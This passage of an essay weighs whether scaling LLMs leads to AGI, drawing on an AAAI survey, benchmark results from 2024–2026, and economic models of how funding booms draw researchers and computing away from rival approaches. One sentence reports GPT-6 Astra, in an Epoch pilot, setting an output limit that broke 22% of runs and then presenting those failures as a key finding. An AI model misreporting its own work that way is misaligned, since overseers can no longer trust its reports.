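The survey in the press reports described earlier, in which 76% doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, comes from the same report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The AAAI chose 24 experienced researchers to write the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and surveyed its wider community on the same topics. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students, and 53% came from North America.

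Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presents the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, which would be 361 people. The number may be much smaller, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered questions on robots, and slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% represents between about 110 and 200 people, who chose the topic out of interest.

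The question's wording also matters. "Scaling up current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs but leaves out much of what developers do with them. Someone could expect larger versions of 2024's models to fall short of AGI but expect LLMs with better training methods to reach it. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in efficiency mostly to many small changes in method, and LLMs could reach AGI through such changes even if the 76% were right.

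Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents consider neural networks incomplete. When asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% of those who answered said at least half, and 76.9% thought it very important to integrate learning with reasoning. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority doubted that neural networks alone would be enough. But "half" is hard to define here. An LLM that spends an hour searching for a proof and a second having a conventional program check it might count as mostly neural by running time, even though its result would be unreliable without the checker.

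Henry Kautz, one of the 24 authors, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that their perception lags the technology by a year or two. If he is right, some respondents in 2024 and 2025 were judging models from 2023.

### What happened next

Chollet published a test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns each pair's first grid into its second, then apply it to a new grid. Because each puzzle has its own rule, memory should help very little. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5%. That December o3, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, scored 75.7% within the test's computing limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

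Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the leading models again scored in single digits. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, compared with about 60% for the average person. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games that people can solve without instructions. The leading models scored below 1% at launch.

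In less than a year, models went from near failure on the second version to scoring well above the average person. Developers can train models on similar puzzles, so the gain may not extend to every kind of new problem. The extra computing that o3 needed also supports Chollet's view that such systems learn inefficiently. He wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make new tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This definition is reasonable, but a funder can't use it to judge an approach in advance, because an approach meets it only once it has reached AGI.

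The change was larger in mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI introduced the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its set of difficult math problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

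A model can't solve an open problem by recalling a known answer, as it might on a test. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026, including a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an outside force added, can become infinite in finite time. They also list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published another refutation that month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and says that its model found the core algorithm with no human input.

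An OpenAI system also produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, and that the written proof is 1,147 pages long. At 400 words a page, that is about 460,000 words. LeCun's formula shows how much a proof of that length depends on correcting mistakes. If the chance of an irrecoverable error were only one in 100,000 per word, a system that could not correct itself would have about a 1% chance of finishing without such an error.

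These results refute the broad claim that systems built on LLMs can only recombine answers they have seen. They are weaker evidence about other things people do, because mathematics is unusual in that a program can check a formal proof step by step. This lets a model try many ideas and keep only those that work.

Paid work is a harder test in that respect. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects, such as design and video work, and had people judge whether a client would accept the results as at least equal to a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is a large improvement in 13 months, though the agent's work still fell short on most projects.

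Epoch has also tried to automate its own work with AI. In February 2026 one of its researchers tested models on his tasks, and they failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial in October, in which the leading models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

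By November Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the best average to 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general ability index. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Models show a similar weakness in AI research itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), they reached at most 15% of the gain from a training method that people had recently invented. In *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), the best of 13 models closed 29.7% of the gap between a basic solution and a perfect one.

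*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" fairly describes a system that can solve an open problem in physics but can't plan an experiment to Epoch's standard. It is much harder to tell whether the weak spots come from a missing component or from insufficient training. The Epoch scores don't settle this, since a missing component and a shortage of good training examples could both produce the same bad experiment.

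The criticism that LLMs do not learn after training has also become less clear-cut. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially. Their parameters presumably stayed the same between games, so the lessons had to be in text that the models could reread. That seems to be enough for a board game. Sutton could fairly reply that a person learns more from ten years in a profession than anyone could write down.

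LeCun made an unusually specific prediction about the physical world in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said no model trained on text alone, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object resting on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Text evidently contains more physics than he thought, but describing what happens to an object is still much easier for AI systems than picking it up.

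### Old approach or new one?

How good the critics' record looks depends on what counts as an LLM. When Marcus wrote in 2018, and for several years afterwards, scaling a language model mostly meant training a larger network to predict more text. Since late 2024 developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, often many times each, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct result. Models also use tools to run the programs they write, search the web and check their proofs.

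One can reasonably call this the same approach, because the network is still usually a transformer, its abilities still depend on training with huge amounts of text, and the same companies build it with the same kind of chips. But one can also call it new, because the model learns partly from results and not only from what people wrote, and because conventional programs do some of the reasoning.

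The critics tend to see the new methods as support for their own views. Chollet called o3 a breakthrough that could adapt to tasks it had not seen before, unlike earlier GPT models, though he did not consider it AGI. He thought it probably worked by searching through possible chains of reasoning, which is close to what he had recommended. In 2025 he co-founded the company Ndea to combine neural networks with program search. Marcus argued in July 2025 that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated his position, because they did better when they could run symbolic code.

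Sutton's position is harder to classify. He and David Silver praised AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built around a pre-trained language model, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). AlphaProof learned from a limited number of human proofs and then from a vast number of its own attempts. But five months later Sutton told Patel that he still considered LLMs a dead end, because reinforcement learning before release does not enable a system to keep learning afterwards. LeCun conceded the least. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, and still regarded LLMs as useful but not a route to human-level intelligence. All four took these positions before the proofs of autumn 2026.

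Whether reinforcement learning and tools count as part of the old approach or as a new one matters less to the argument about money than it seems, because the spending on text prediction produced something the later systems needed in either case. Critics underestimated the old approach if it includes these methods; otherwise they were right that predicting text would not be enough, but the money spent on LLMs also produced the replacement. A critic can avoid this conclusion only by arguing that the present systems are a dead end too, as Sutton and LeCun do, or that the better method would have arrived sooner if people had spent less time on scaling first.

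### Track records

In 2009, the organisers of AGI-09 asked researchers there about neural networks, probability theory, logic that can handle uncertainty, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamical systems (systems whose parts feed back on one another in complicated ways), and designs that combine several of these. Goertzel and colleagues report that no specific technique received strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory had the most supporters. The researchers strongly agreed that integrating a wide range of approaches was better than relying on one.

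This judgement is hard to assess. Within three years neural networks had begun the rise that led to LLMs, and a funder who had asked these specialists for the single best approach to back would have had no particular reason to choose neural networks. But a system that combines a neural network with reinforcement learning, web search and a proof checker is a kind of integrated design. One respondent also made a point close to today's complaint about LLMs, that a machine might pass a third-grade exam because of advances in language processing without being as intelligent as a third grader.

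Neural networks had already been through two long periods of neglect. After *Perceptrons*, most of the field's money and attention went to symbolic AI. Interest returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a practical method for training networks with several layers. By the early 2000s many machine-learning researchers had turned away again, to methods that were easier to analyse and often worked better on the small datasets of the time. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, and within a few years most researchers in the field had changed their minds about neural networks.

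People who dismissed neural networks in 2000 were right that they were inefficient at the time. The networks performed poorly because computers were slow and there was little data to train them on. Then chips improved and the internet filled with photographs. Few people in 2000 could have known that processors designed for video games would suit neural networks so well.

Enthusiasts have done no better. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The history of neural networks also doesn't show that dismissed approaches usually succeed later. The Cyc project began writing down common-sense knowledge by hand in 1984. Many researchers doubted that this would lead to human-level intelligence, and so far they have been right. People tell the story of neural networks because they succeeded, and don't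 tell similar stories about approaches that researchers abandoned for good reason.

A critic doesn't have to be certain that an approach is flawed to expect extra money to slow progress, though. It depends on how likely the critic thinks the approach is to fail, and on how much the money would speed or slow progress in each case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boom in LLMs brings AGI forward by 20 years if LLMs can reach it, and delays it by five years if they can't, because other approaches lose people and computing power. If p is the probability that LLMs can reach AGI, the expected gain is 20p − 5(1 − p) years, which is zero when p is 20%. A critic who gives LLMs a 10% chance should therefore expect the boom to delay AGI by two and a half years on average. At 30%, the expected effect is to bring AGI forward by the same amount.

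Both of those people might well have ticked "unlikely" in the AAAI survey. On these numbers, the money looks harmful on average only to a critic who is more than 80% sure that LLMs cannot reach AGI. A shorter delay raises that threshold, to 95% for a delay of one year.

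## How money for one approach draws people and computing away from others

The five-year delay in that example was invented, but some critics of LLMs think money and attention have caused a delay of about that size. In June 2024 Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said this was because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their research and because LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", taking resources that could have gone to everything else.

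Marcus made a similar argument in a May 2025 interview with the news agency AFP, published in The Star as *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*. He said that when everyone commits fully to LLMs, any better alternative "gets starved out". He expected this to delay AI that can help with more than coding, and called it "a waste of resources".

Ben Goertzel used the same phrase in 2026 to make a weaker claim than Chollet and Marcus. They argue that the money slows progress, while he argues that it could do more good elsewhere. In Fast Company's *The AI industry's massive bet on transformer models may not be enough*, he complained that companies were copying GPT in different versions and that all these LLMs were "doing about the same thing". But he also praised the range of approaches at Google DeepMind and thought AGI could arrive within a few years.

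Chollet's figure has to be mostly a forecast. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the boom, in November 2022, 19 months before the interview. Even if all useful work on other approaches had stopped then, the field would have lost only 19 months by the interview. To lose five years, that work would have to stop for five years or proceed at half speed for ten.

Six months after the interview, OpenAI announced o3. Chollet called the model a breakthrough and thought it probably worked much as he had recommended. OpenAI, which he had blamed for the delay, had paid for it with money that LLMs attracted. A smaller and more varied field might still have built such a model sooner, but it is hard to believe it would have done so ten years sooner.

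Chollet also told Patel that around 2015 a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, and that progress was faster because they explored more directions. A thousand is surely an exaggeration, since attendance at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, only roughly quadrupled between 2015 and 2024. He gave no measure of progress, and scores on his own test suggest the opposite. According to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*, the best contest score rose from 20% in his early contests to 34% by June 2024. By December, o3 had more than doubled that score outside the contest.

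### How a boom takes people from other approaches

A doctorate usually takes about five years, and few people can run a project the day they finish. So if LLM companies double their budgets in January, the world will have about as many experienced AI researchers in December as it did before the increase. The companies can spend the extra money on computers, but if they want more experienced people, they have to hire them away from other employers.

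Money for one approach draws researchers away from others by raising pay. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Universities and small companies with different ideas can't match that. Much of the new money then goes to people who would have worked on AI anyway, which adds no research. When a researcher leaves a rival approach, it loses her work and the students she would have trained in it.

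Students respond to the same incentives. New doctoral students consider which skills employers want, and they can only choose among the supervisors who remain. If most grant reviewers work on LLMs, a proposal that builds on LLMs is easier to explain to them and probably easier to fund. Five years later, more of the field's young researchers know how to train an LLM and fewer know other approaches.

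Money for one approach also draws computing away from others, because most researchers who train neural networks need the same chips, whatever their approach. During a shortage, a group that wants a few hundred chips for one experiment has to pay prices bid up by much larger customers. Approaches that rely on mathematical theory, or on searching through small programs, may be barely affected.

This competition for people and computing should matter most at the start of a boom. High pay attracts more students and high chip prices lead companies to build more factories, so the supply of researchers and chips eventually grows. An approach could therefore lose people for several years and later have more than it started with.

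In June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million for progress on Chollet's test. Its aim, according to the contest's website as quoted by Freethink, was to redirect research towards architectures that might lead to AGI. The team that won first prize for its score that year used an LLM, which it trained further on the puzzles. LLMs may have been the best tool available, or the contestants may have used them because they already knew how. The result doesn't show which mattered more.

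### Where AI researchers work

Eastwood, in *Study*, an article for MIT's business school, reports figures from a 2023 paper in the journal *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. About 70% of people with AI doctorates were taking jobs in private industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Industry's hiring had grown eightfold since 2006, while the number of university research faculty had stayed roughly flat.

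The gap in computing was even larger. Companies' models were on average 29 times as large as universities' models, and companies built 96% of the largest models each year. In 2021 American government agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research, about as much as Google had spent on DeepMind in 2019. Industry's share of notable models has since grown, from 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics.

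These figures show that universities have missed most of the growth, but not that they have shrunk. The number of faculty has stayed flat. The share of new doctorate holders who stay out of industry has dropped from about 80% to about 30%, but if the number of new doctorate holders has grown by a factor of 2.7 or more, at least as many stay out as before.

In the article, Ahmed worries mainly that fewer academics will be left to train the next generation, and that young researchers will be more likely to follow industry's lead if companies set the tests by which everyone measures progress. Flat faculty numbers fit that worry fairly well, because each professor now has more students to teach, and those students have better-paid jobs available elsewhere.

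But a researcher's employer doesn't show which approach they work on. Someone who joins Google DeepMind may work on something other than LLMs, and a professor who stays at a university may work only on LLMs. To measure displacement, someone would have to count researchers by what they work on.

### Why researchers crowd together

*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) offers an economic explanation of why researchers might neglect an alternative even when they know it is valuable. In its example, an inventor who improves petrol engines can sell the improvement now, while one who improves electric cars has to wait until people want them, and by then somebody else will probably have made a better version. That version may build on the earlier one, so society gains from the early work, but the first inventor earns nothing from it.

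In Acemoglu's simplest model, a scientist divides one unit of time between the technology that people use now and an alternative that nobody will buy yet. He spends x on the current technology and the rest on the alternative. His chance of improving a technology is h, which rises with the time he gives it, though each extra hour adds less than the one before. In the next period the alternative replaces the current technology with probability p. By then other scientists have overtaken his improvement with probability v, and if they have, he no longer earns anything from it. He does best when:

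**h′(x)[1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] = h′(1 − x)p(1 − v)**

Here h′ is the extra chance of success from a little more time. The left side is the reward for spending that time on the current technology, which comes immediately and may come again later. The right side is the reward for spending it on the alternative, which comes only if the world switches and nobody has overtaken him.

Invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose the chance of success is the square root of the time spent, p and v are both 0.5, and each improvement raises quality by half. The scientist then gives the alternative about 4% of his time, while a planner who also counted the benefits to later inventors would want him to give it about 13%. If v rises to 0.9, the scientist gives it about 0.2%, and the planner would want about 15%.

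In this model, a boom could reduce the total work on the alternative. If new money brings in so many competitors that v rises from 0.5 to 0.9, each scientist cuts his work on the alternative by a factor of 17, so the number of scientists would have to grow 17-fold to keep the total from falling.

The full version of the model is harder to apply to LLMs. Acemoglu proves that moving some scientists to the alternatives would raise long-run growth, but only if new technologies replace old ones often enough. On his assumptions, replacements would have to be at least as frequent as improvements to the old technologies. Developers improve LLMs several times a year, and so far nothing has replaced them. If something does, it will probably happen once, after many rounds of improvement.

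Acemoglu also assumes at first that scientists care only about profit. When he lets them differ in ability, taste or belief, some work on the alternative anyway, and he suggests this as a reason to have universities. Marcus and Goertzel are good examples of such scientists. Acemoglu also warns that several cases in which a neglected technology turned out well would not prove that backing more of them was a good bet at the time. This warning applies to the history of neural networks before 2012, which critics of LLMs often cite.

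*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) studies how researchers crowd into some of the problems they could solve today. Its example has two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it. If both work on the same problem, they have a 1/2 chance between them and split the expected reward equally.

Suppose one researcher is already working on the valuable problem. If the second joins him, she raises the chance of a solution by 1/8, which is worth 3/8 to society. She would add just as much by working on the other problem alone. But she joins him because she expects to earn 3/4 from the valuable problem, half of it at his expense, and only 3/8 from the other.

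The bias gets worse with a second period, because a valuable problem that nobody solves this year will still be available next year. Society then does slightly better if the two researchers start on different problems, with an expected value of 2.55 instead of 2.50, but both still choose the valuable one. In a version with many problems and a fixed number of researchers, the best allocation yields up to about 20% more than competition. Hopenhayn and Squintani think losses can be far larger once researchers move from one problem to the next.

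Those losses are relative to the best possible use of the same researchers, though, so they support the claim that money could do more good elsewhere. What happens when the field grows is a different matter. In the standard case they solve, the number of researchers on a problem worth z is:

**m = z/π − r/λ**

where π is what each researcher can expect to earn, r is the interest rate and λ is how quickly a researcher makes discoveries. If more researchers enter the field, π falls and m rises for every problem that people work on, including the unpopular ones. If instead one problem becomes more lucrative and the number of researchers stays the same, π rises and every other problem loses people.

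A boom in LLMs makes work on them pay better almost at once, and it enlarges the whole workforce over several years. Whether a rival approach ends up with fewer people depends on which effect is larger at the time. The model supports Chollet's claim best in the first years of a boom, and less well later. Because it describes separate problems rather than competing ways to solve the same one, it suits a choice between chatbots and robots better than a choice between two routes to AGI.

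### Racing for quick results

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms race to make easy discoveries and pass over more valuable ones. Firms also prefer projects that let them keep more of the value they create, a second distortion that can push them towards difficult inventions. According to Hopenhayn and Squintani, Bryan and Lemus show these distortions in a model in which researchers can switch projects freely and never duplicate each other's work. The bias towards easy discoveries therefore doesn't depend on duplicated work or difficulty in switching projects.

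An invented example shows how a race changes a firm's choice. A firm can work on a quick project worth $10 million, with a 1 in 12 chance of finishing in any month, or on a better one worth $30 million, with a 1 in 48 chance. Whoever finishes first takes the whole market. A firm with no rivals should usually choose the better project, because nobody else can take the market while it works. But if there are so many rivals that one will almost certainly finish this month, only this month's chance matters. The quick project is then worth about $830,000 and the better one about $625,000, so the firm chooses the quick one.

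More competitors make this worse. *Crises and the Direction of Innovation* (2021), which grew out of research on Covid-19, argues that as a crisis deepens and more firms see a chance of profit, they shift their effort towards quicker and less valuable projects. Each firm ignores how its quick invention reduces the value of a later, better one. Something similar happens in science, where researchers compete to publish first. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, found that the most promising projects in structural biology attracted the most competition, and that scientists finished them faster but did them less well.

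Rewards such as patents and prizes may leave society worse off than no policy at all, because they can push firms further in the wrong direction, according to another version of Bryan and Lemus's abstract reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017).

Racing is the best theoretical support for the claim that extra money can do harm, because the money attracts competitors, who make everyone hurry. In AI, a company that expects a rival to release a better chatbot next month might see little reason to give its best people four years to work on a new kind of learning.

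However, this argument assumes that the quick project reduces demand for the better one. One slightly better chatbot does reduce demand for another, but AGI would be worth a great deal even if good chatbots were common. An investor who believes a slow approach will reach AGI therefore needs to hurry only if someone else is following the same approach, or if he thinks LLMs might also reach AGI.

### Did AI research become narrower?

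Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of narrowing in papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work, often before a journal has accepted it. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020, identified those about AI and used a program to group the words in their summaries into topics. The program produced 750 topics, and they removed 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret. They then measured diversity in three ways:

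- **Balance** is how evenly the papers cover the topics.
- **Weitzman diversity** is how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each one has.
- **Rao-Stirling diversity** combines the two, so it is high when many papers cover topics that are far apart.

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and more smoothly. The results were broadly similar when Klinger and colleagues changed how they identified AI papers, used a different program to find topics, or took the same number of papers from each year. In some of these checks, diversity declined slightly towards the end. Topics associated with symbolic AI lost share, while those associated with images and language gained it.

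Companies took part in AI research about ten times as often as in other research, accounting for around 10% of all participation. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, those with company contributors were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, online recommendations and computing hardware, and did less on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

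The gap is less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, allowing for how much each one published. Companies were narrower in 15 of the 18 estimates, but only five of the estimates were statistically significant. Some of the narrowest organisations were leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, alongside Google and Microsoft.

Companies may also influence what others study. Klinger and colleagues found that papers involving a company received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for the rest. Company papers still received about twice as many after allowing for topic, year and number of institutions, and 60% of them had a university co-author. Klinger and colleagues describe the study as descriptive, and it can't show that companies changed anyone's choice of topic.

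The study by Klinger and colleagues is the best measurement of narrowing in AI research, but it gives little support to the claim that rival approaches shrank. It found that diversity stopped rising, not that it fell, and its measures depend on each topic's share of papers. The field was growing fast. 60% of all its papers appeared after 2018, when researchers were posting them at three or more times the yearly rate of the previous five years. A topic could therefore lose two-thirds of its share and still get as many papers a year as before. Klinger and colleagues accept that some of their measures may understate the range of ideas in a growing field.

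Many of the topics are uses of AI, such as medical scans and advertising, that have little to do with choosing a route to AGI. The data also end more than two years before ChatGPT. They show that research had stopped becoming more varied before the boom that Chollet complains about, but they do not cover the boom's effects.

### Money for rival approaches

Other approaches can get a smaller share of funding and still receive more money than before, because the total is much larger. Since the start of 2025, several prominent researchers have raised large sums for companies that aim to go beyond scaling LLMs. The amounts below cover only rounds that the companies announced or the press reported, so they are minimums.

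| Company | Best-known founder | Raised since the start of 2025 | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | about $2 billion | mostly secret |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | about $1.1 billion | reinforcement learning from a system's own experience |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | about $1 billion | world models that predict the results of actions |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | about $1 billion | models of three-dimensional space |
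| Ndea | François Chollet | not disclosed at its launch | program search that neural networks guide |

The known sums total about $5 billion, less than a sixth of what OpenAI spent in 2025. But each of the first four companies raised more than Google reportedly paid for DeepMind in 2014. In the earlier model, the approach that would work began with $100 million of useful effort a year. A company that spends $1 billion over four years spends $250 million a year, so it could replace all of that effort and add more.

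But higher prices could cancel that gain. If the boom has tripled the cost of researchers and computers, the company's $250 million buys only as much work as about $83 million did at the old prices, which is less than the approach had before.

Sutskever, LeCun and Silver would probably have raised much less as founders without the boom in LLMs. They became famous for work on neural networks, and investors who have watched OpenAI's value soar have good reason to bet on whoever might replace it. So the boom has probably drawn money to some rival approaches, even while drawing people away from them.

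The rivals' approaches are less varied than one might expect from the number of companies. All four companies whose methods are public use neural networks, and much of their work needs the same chips. AMI Labs wants its networks to predict an abstract description of what will happen next, instead of the next word. Ineffable Intelligence wants its system to learn by trial and error, without relying on human text. World Labs builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes, which customers might buy whether or not the models lead to AGI. Ndea's system differs most from an ordinary LLM because it is meant to solve a new problem by writing a program for it.

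Large companies also pay for alternatives. Fast Company reports Goertzel's view that researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence are exploring networks that might keep learning after training. He considers the inability to do this a major weakness of today's LLMs. The article argues that the leading laboratories have too much at stake in LLMs to invest seriously in anything fundamentally different. Both could be true if the exploratory teams are small.

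This funding is strong evidence against the claim that investors have underfunded LeCun's or Silver's approach. It is a weaker answer to Marcus, who wants far more work on combining neural networks with explicit logic, although LLM developers now do some of that. It provides almost no evidence about researchers with an unusual idea and no reputation. They may find it harder than ever to hire anyone, and their failure to raise money rarely makes the news.

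### What would show an absolute loss

To show that the boom has left an approach with less than it had, a critic would have to choose the approach and compare it before and after. Counting its share of papers or money isn't enough. Better evidence would include:

- how many experienced researchers worked on it before the boom, and how many do now
- how much computing they can use, measured in hours on a given chip instead of dollars
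- how many people left for jobs in LLMs, and whether anyone equally capable replaced them
- whether its results slowed down compared with those of a similar field from which LLM companies hired few people

The comparison with a similar field matters because researchers also leave approaches for good reasons. The number who leave doesn't show whether the approach stopped producing results or higher pay drew them away. Departures after a sudden event unrelated to the approach's merits, such as a company opening a laboratory nearby, would be better evidence that money drew people away.

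In 2015, Uber hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center to work on self-driving cars. The centre lost a good deal of expertise, but many of those people kept working on similar problems with a larger budget, so research on self-driving cars may well have gained. The loss would have been to their other work at the centre, such as robots for farming or mining.

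Meta is a more recent case. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, some of them at FAIR, the long-term research laboratory that LeCun had founded, while still hiring for its newest team of LLM researchers. LeCun left at the end of the year, and by March 2026 AMI Labs had raised its $1 billion. His approach lost out to LLMs within Meta but probably gained overall. An approach without a founder as famous as LeCun might have suffered the same cuts and raised nothing.

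## Why a large field is hard to redirect

An approach can keep all its researchers and computers and still fail because the rest of the field never adopts it. This may become more likely as a field grows, for two reasons. Researchers can't read everything, so in a large field they may rely more on ideas they already know. A popular approach also becomes easier to work on as more people join it, which can lead to lock-in, where a field stays with an approach because switching is difficult, even if a better one exists. Extra money could therefore help a weak approach stay dominant just by making the field bigger, without drawing researchers away from its rivals.

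### Too many papers to read

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, describe two ways a field's growth might hold back new ideas. The first is by overloading reviewers. A reviewer who faces thousands of new papers a year has no time to weigh each on its merits, so she judges them by how they relate to work she already knows. A paper that fits nothing familiar is harder to publish and easier to ignore. Researchers respond by presenting their work as an extension of famous papers, and some avoid ideas they can't present that way.

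The other reason is that new ideas keep each other from being noticed. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. If grains fall slowly and the pile settles after each one, a single grain can sometimes start an avalanche across the whole pile. If they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far. An idea usually spreads when a few people read and cite it, which brings it to the attention of others. This process may never start if dozens of other new ideas appear in the same month.

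To test this, Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in the Web of Science, a database of scholarly papers. The papers covered 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations among them, and AI was one of the ten largest subjects. For each subject, they compared the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. They used a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the order stays the same and is near 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

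They also measured how disruptive each paper was. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the older work it built on, and as developing that work if they usually cite both.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's top 50 and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| New papers that are more disruptive than developing | 49% | 13% |
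| New papers in the top 5% for disruptiveness | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Typical time for a successful paper to join the most-cited 0.1% (papers from 1980) | 9 years | under 1 year |

The last row fits the sandpile theory. A paper in a small subject can gain readers gradually for years before it becomes famous, whereas the few papers that become famous in a very large subject do so almost at once.

Researchers also seem to cite the most-cited papers more often as their field grows. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* follows individual authors in electrical engineering, the largest subject. When the subject was ten times larger, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper from the most-cited 0.1%. The size of the subject when an author started out made much less difference. This suggests that authors were responding more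 to the number of papers in the field at the time than to their training.

The study is correlational, though, and large subjects tend to be older. A young subject may try many ideas, settle on a good one and grow because of it, in which case the settled canon causes the growth. Chu and Evans accept that they can't rule this out. When they control for the calendar year and lasting differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers adds only 0.09 to the correlation, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Growth from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would add 0.18, a little over a third of the increase in the table.

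Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. Chu and Evans point out that the same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet hardly anyone would deny that the field has progressed since then. The paper describes a way to measure how much protein a sample contains. Biologists keep citing it because they still need to measure protein, whatever new ideas they are testing.

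In the table, the larger subject has a lower percentage of highly disruptive papers but a higher number of them. If 8.8% of 1,000 papers a year are highly disruptive, that is 88 papers, while 0.6% of 100,000 is 600. A hundred times as many papers therefore produce only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. Somebody must have noticed these papers, because Chu and Evans's measure depends on later citations, so they couldn't dismiss the increase by arguing that ideas are no use if nobody notices them.

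Another difficulty in applying Chu and Evans's results to the dispute about AGI is that they counted papers rather than money. The two often rise together, because grants pay for researchers and researchers write papers. But the companies that now spend the most on AI write few of the field's papers.

### Research that outsiders cannot see

*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper") (许, 2026) describes a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team. It covered all 317 AI companies that were privately owned and worth over $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a scientific paper, even one posted without peer review. Together the companies accounted for about one in every thousand AI papers in 2025. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

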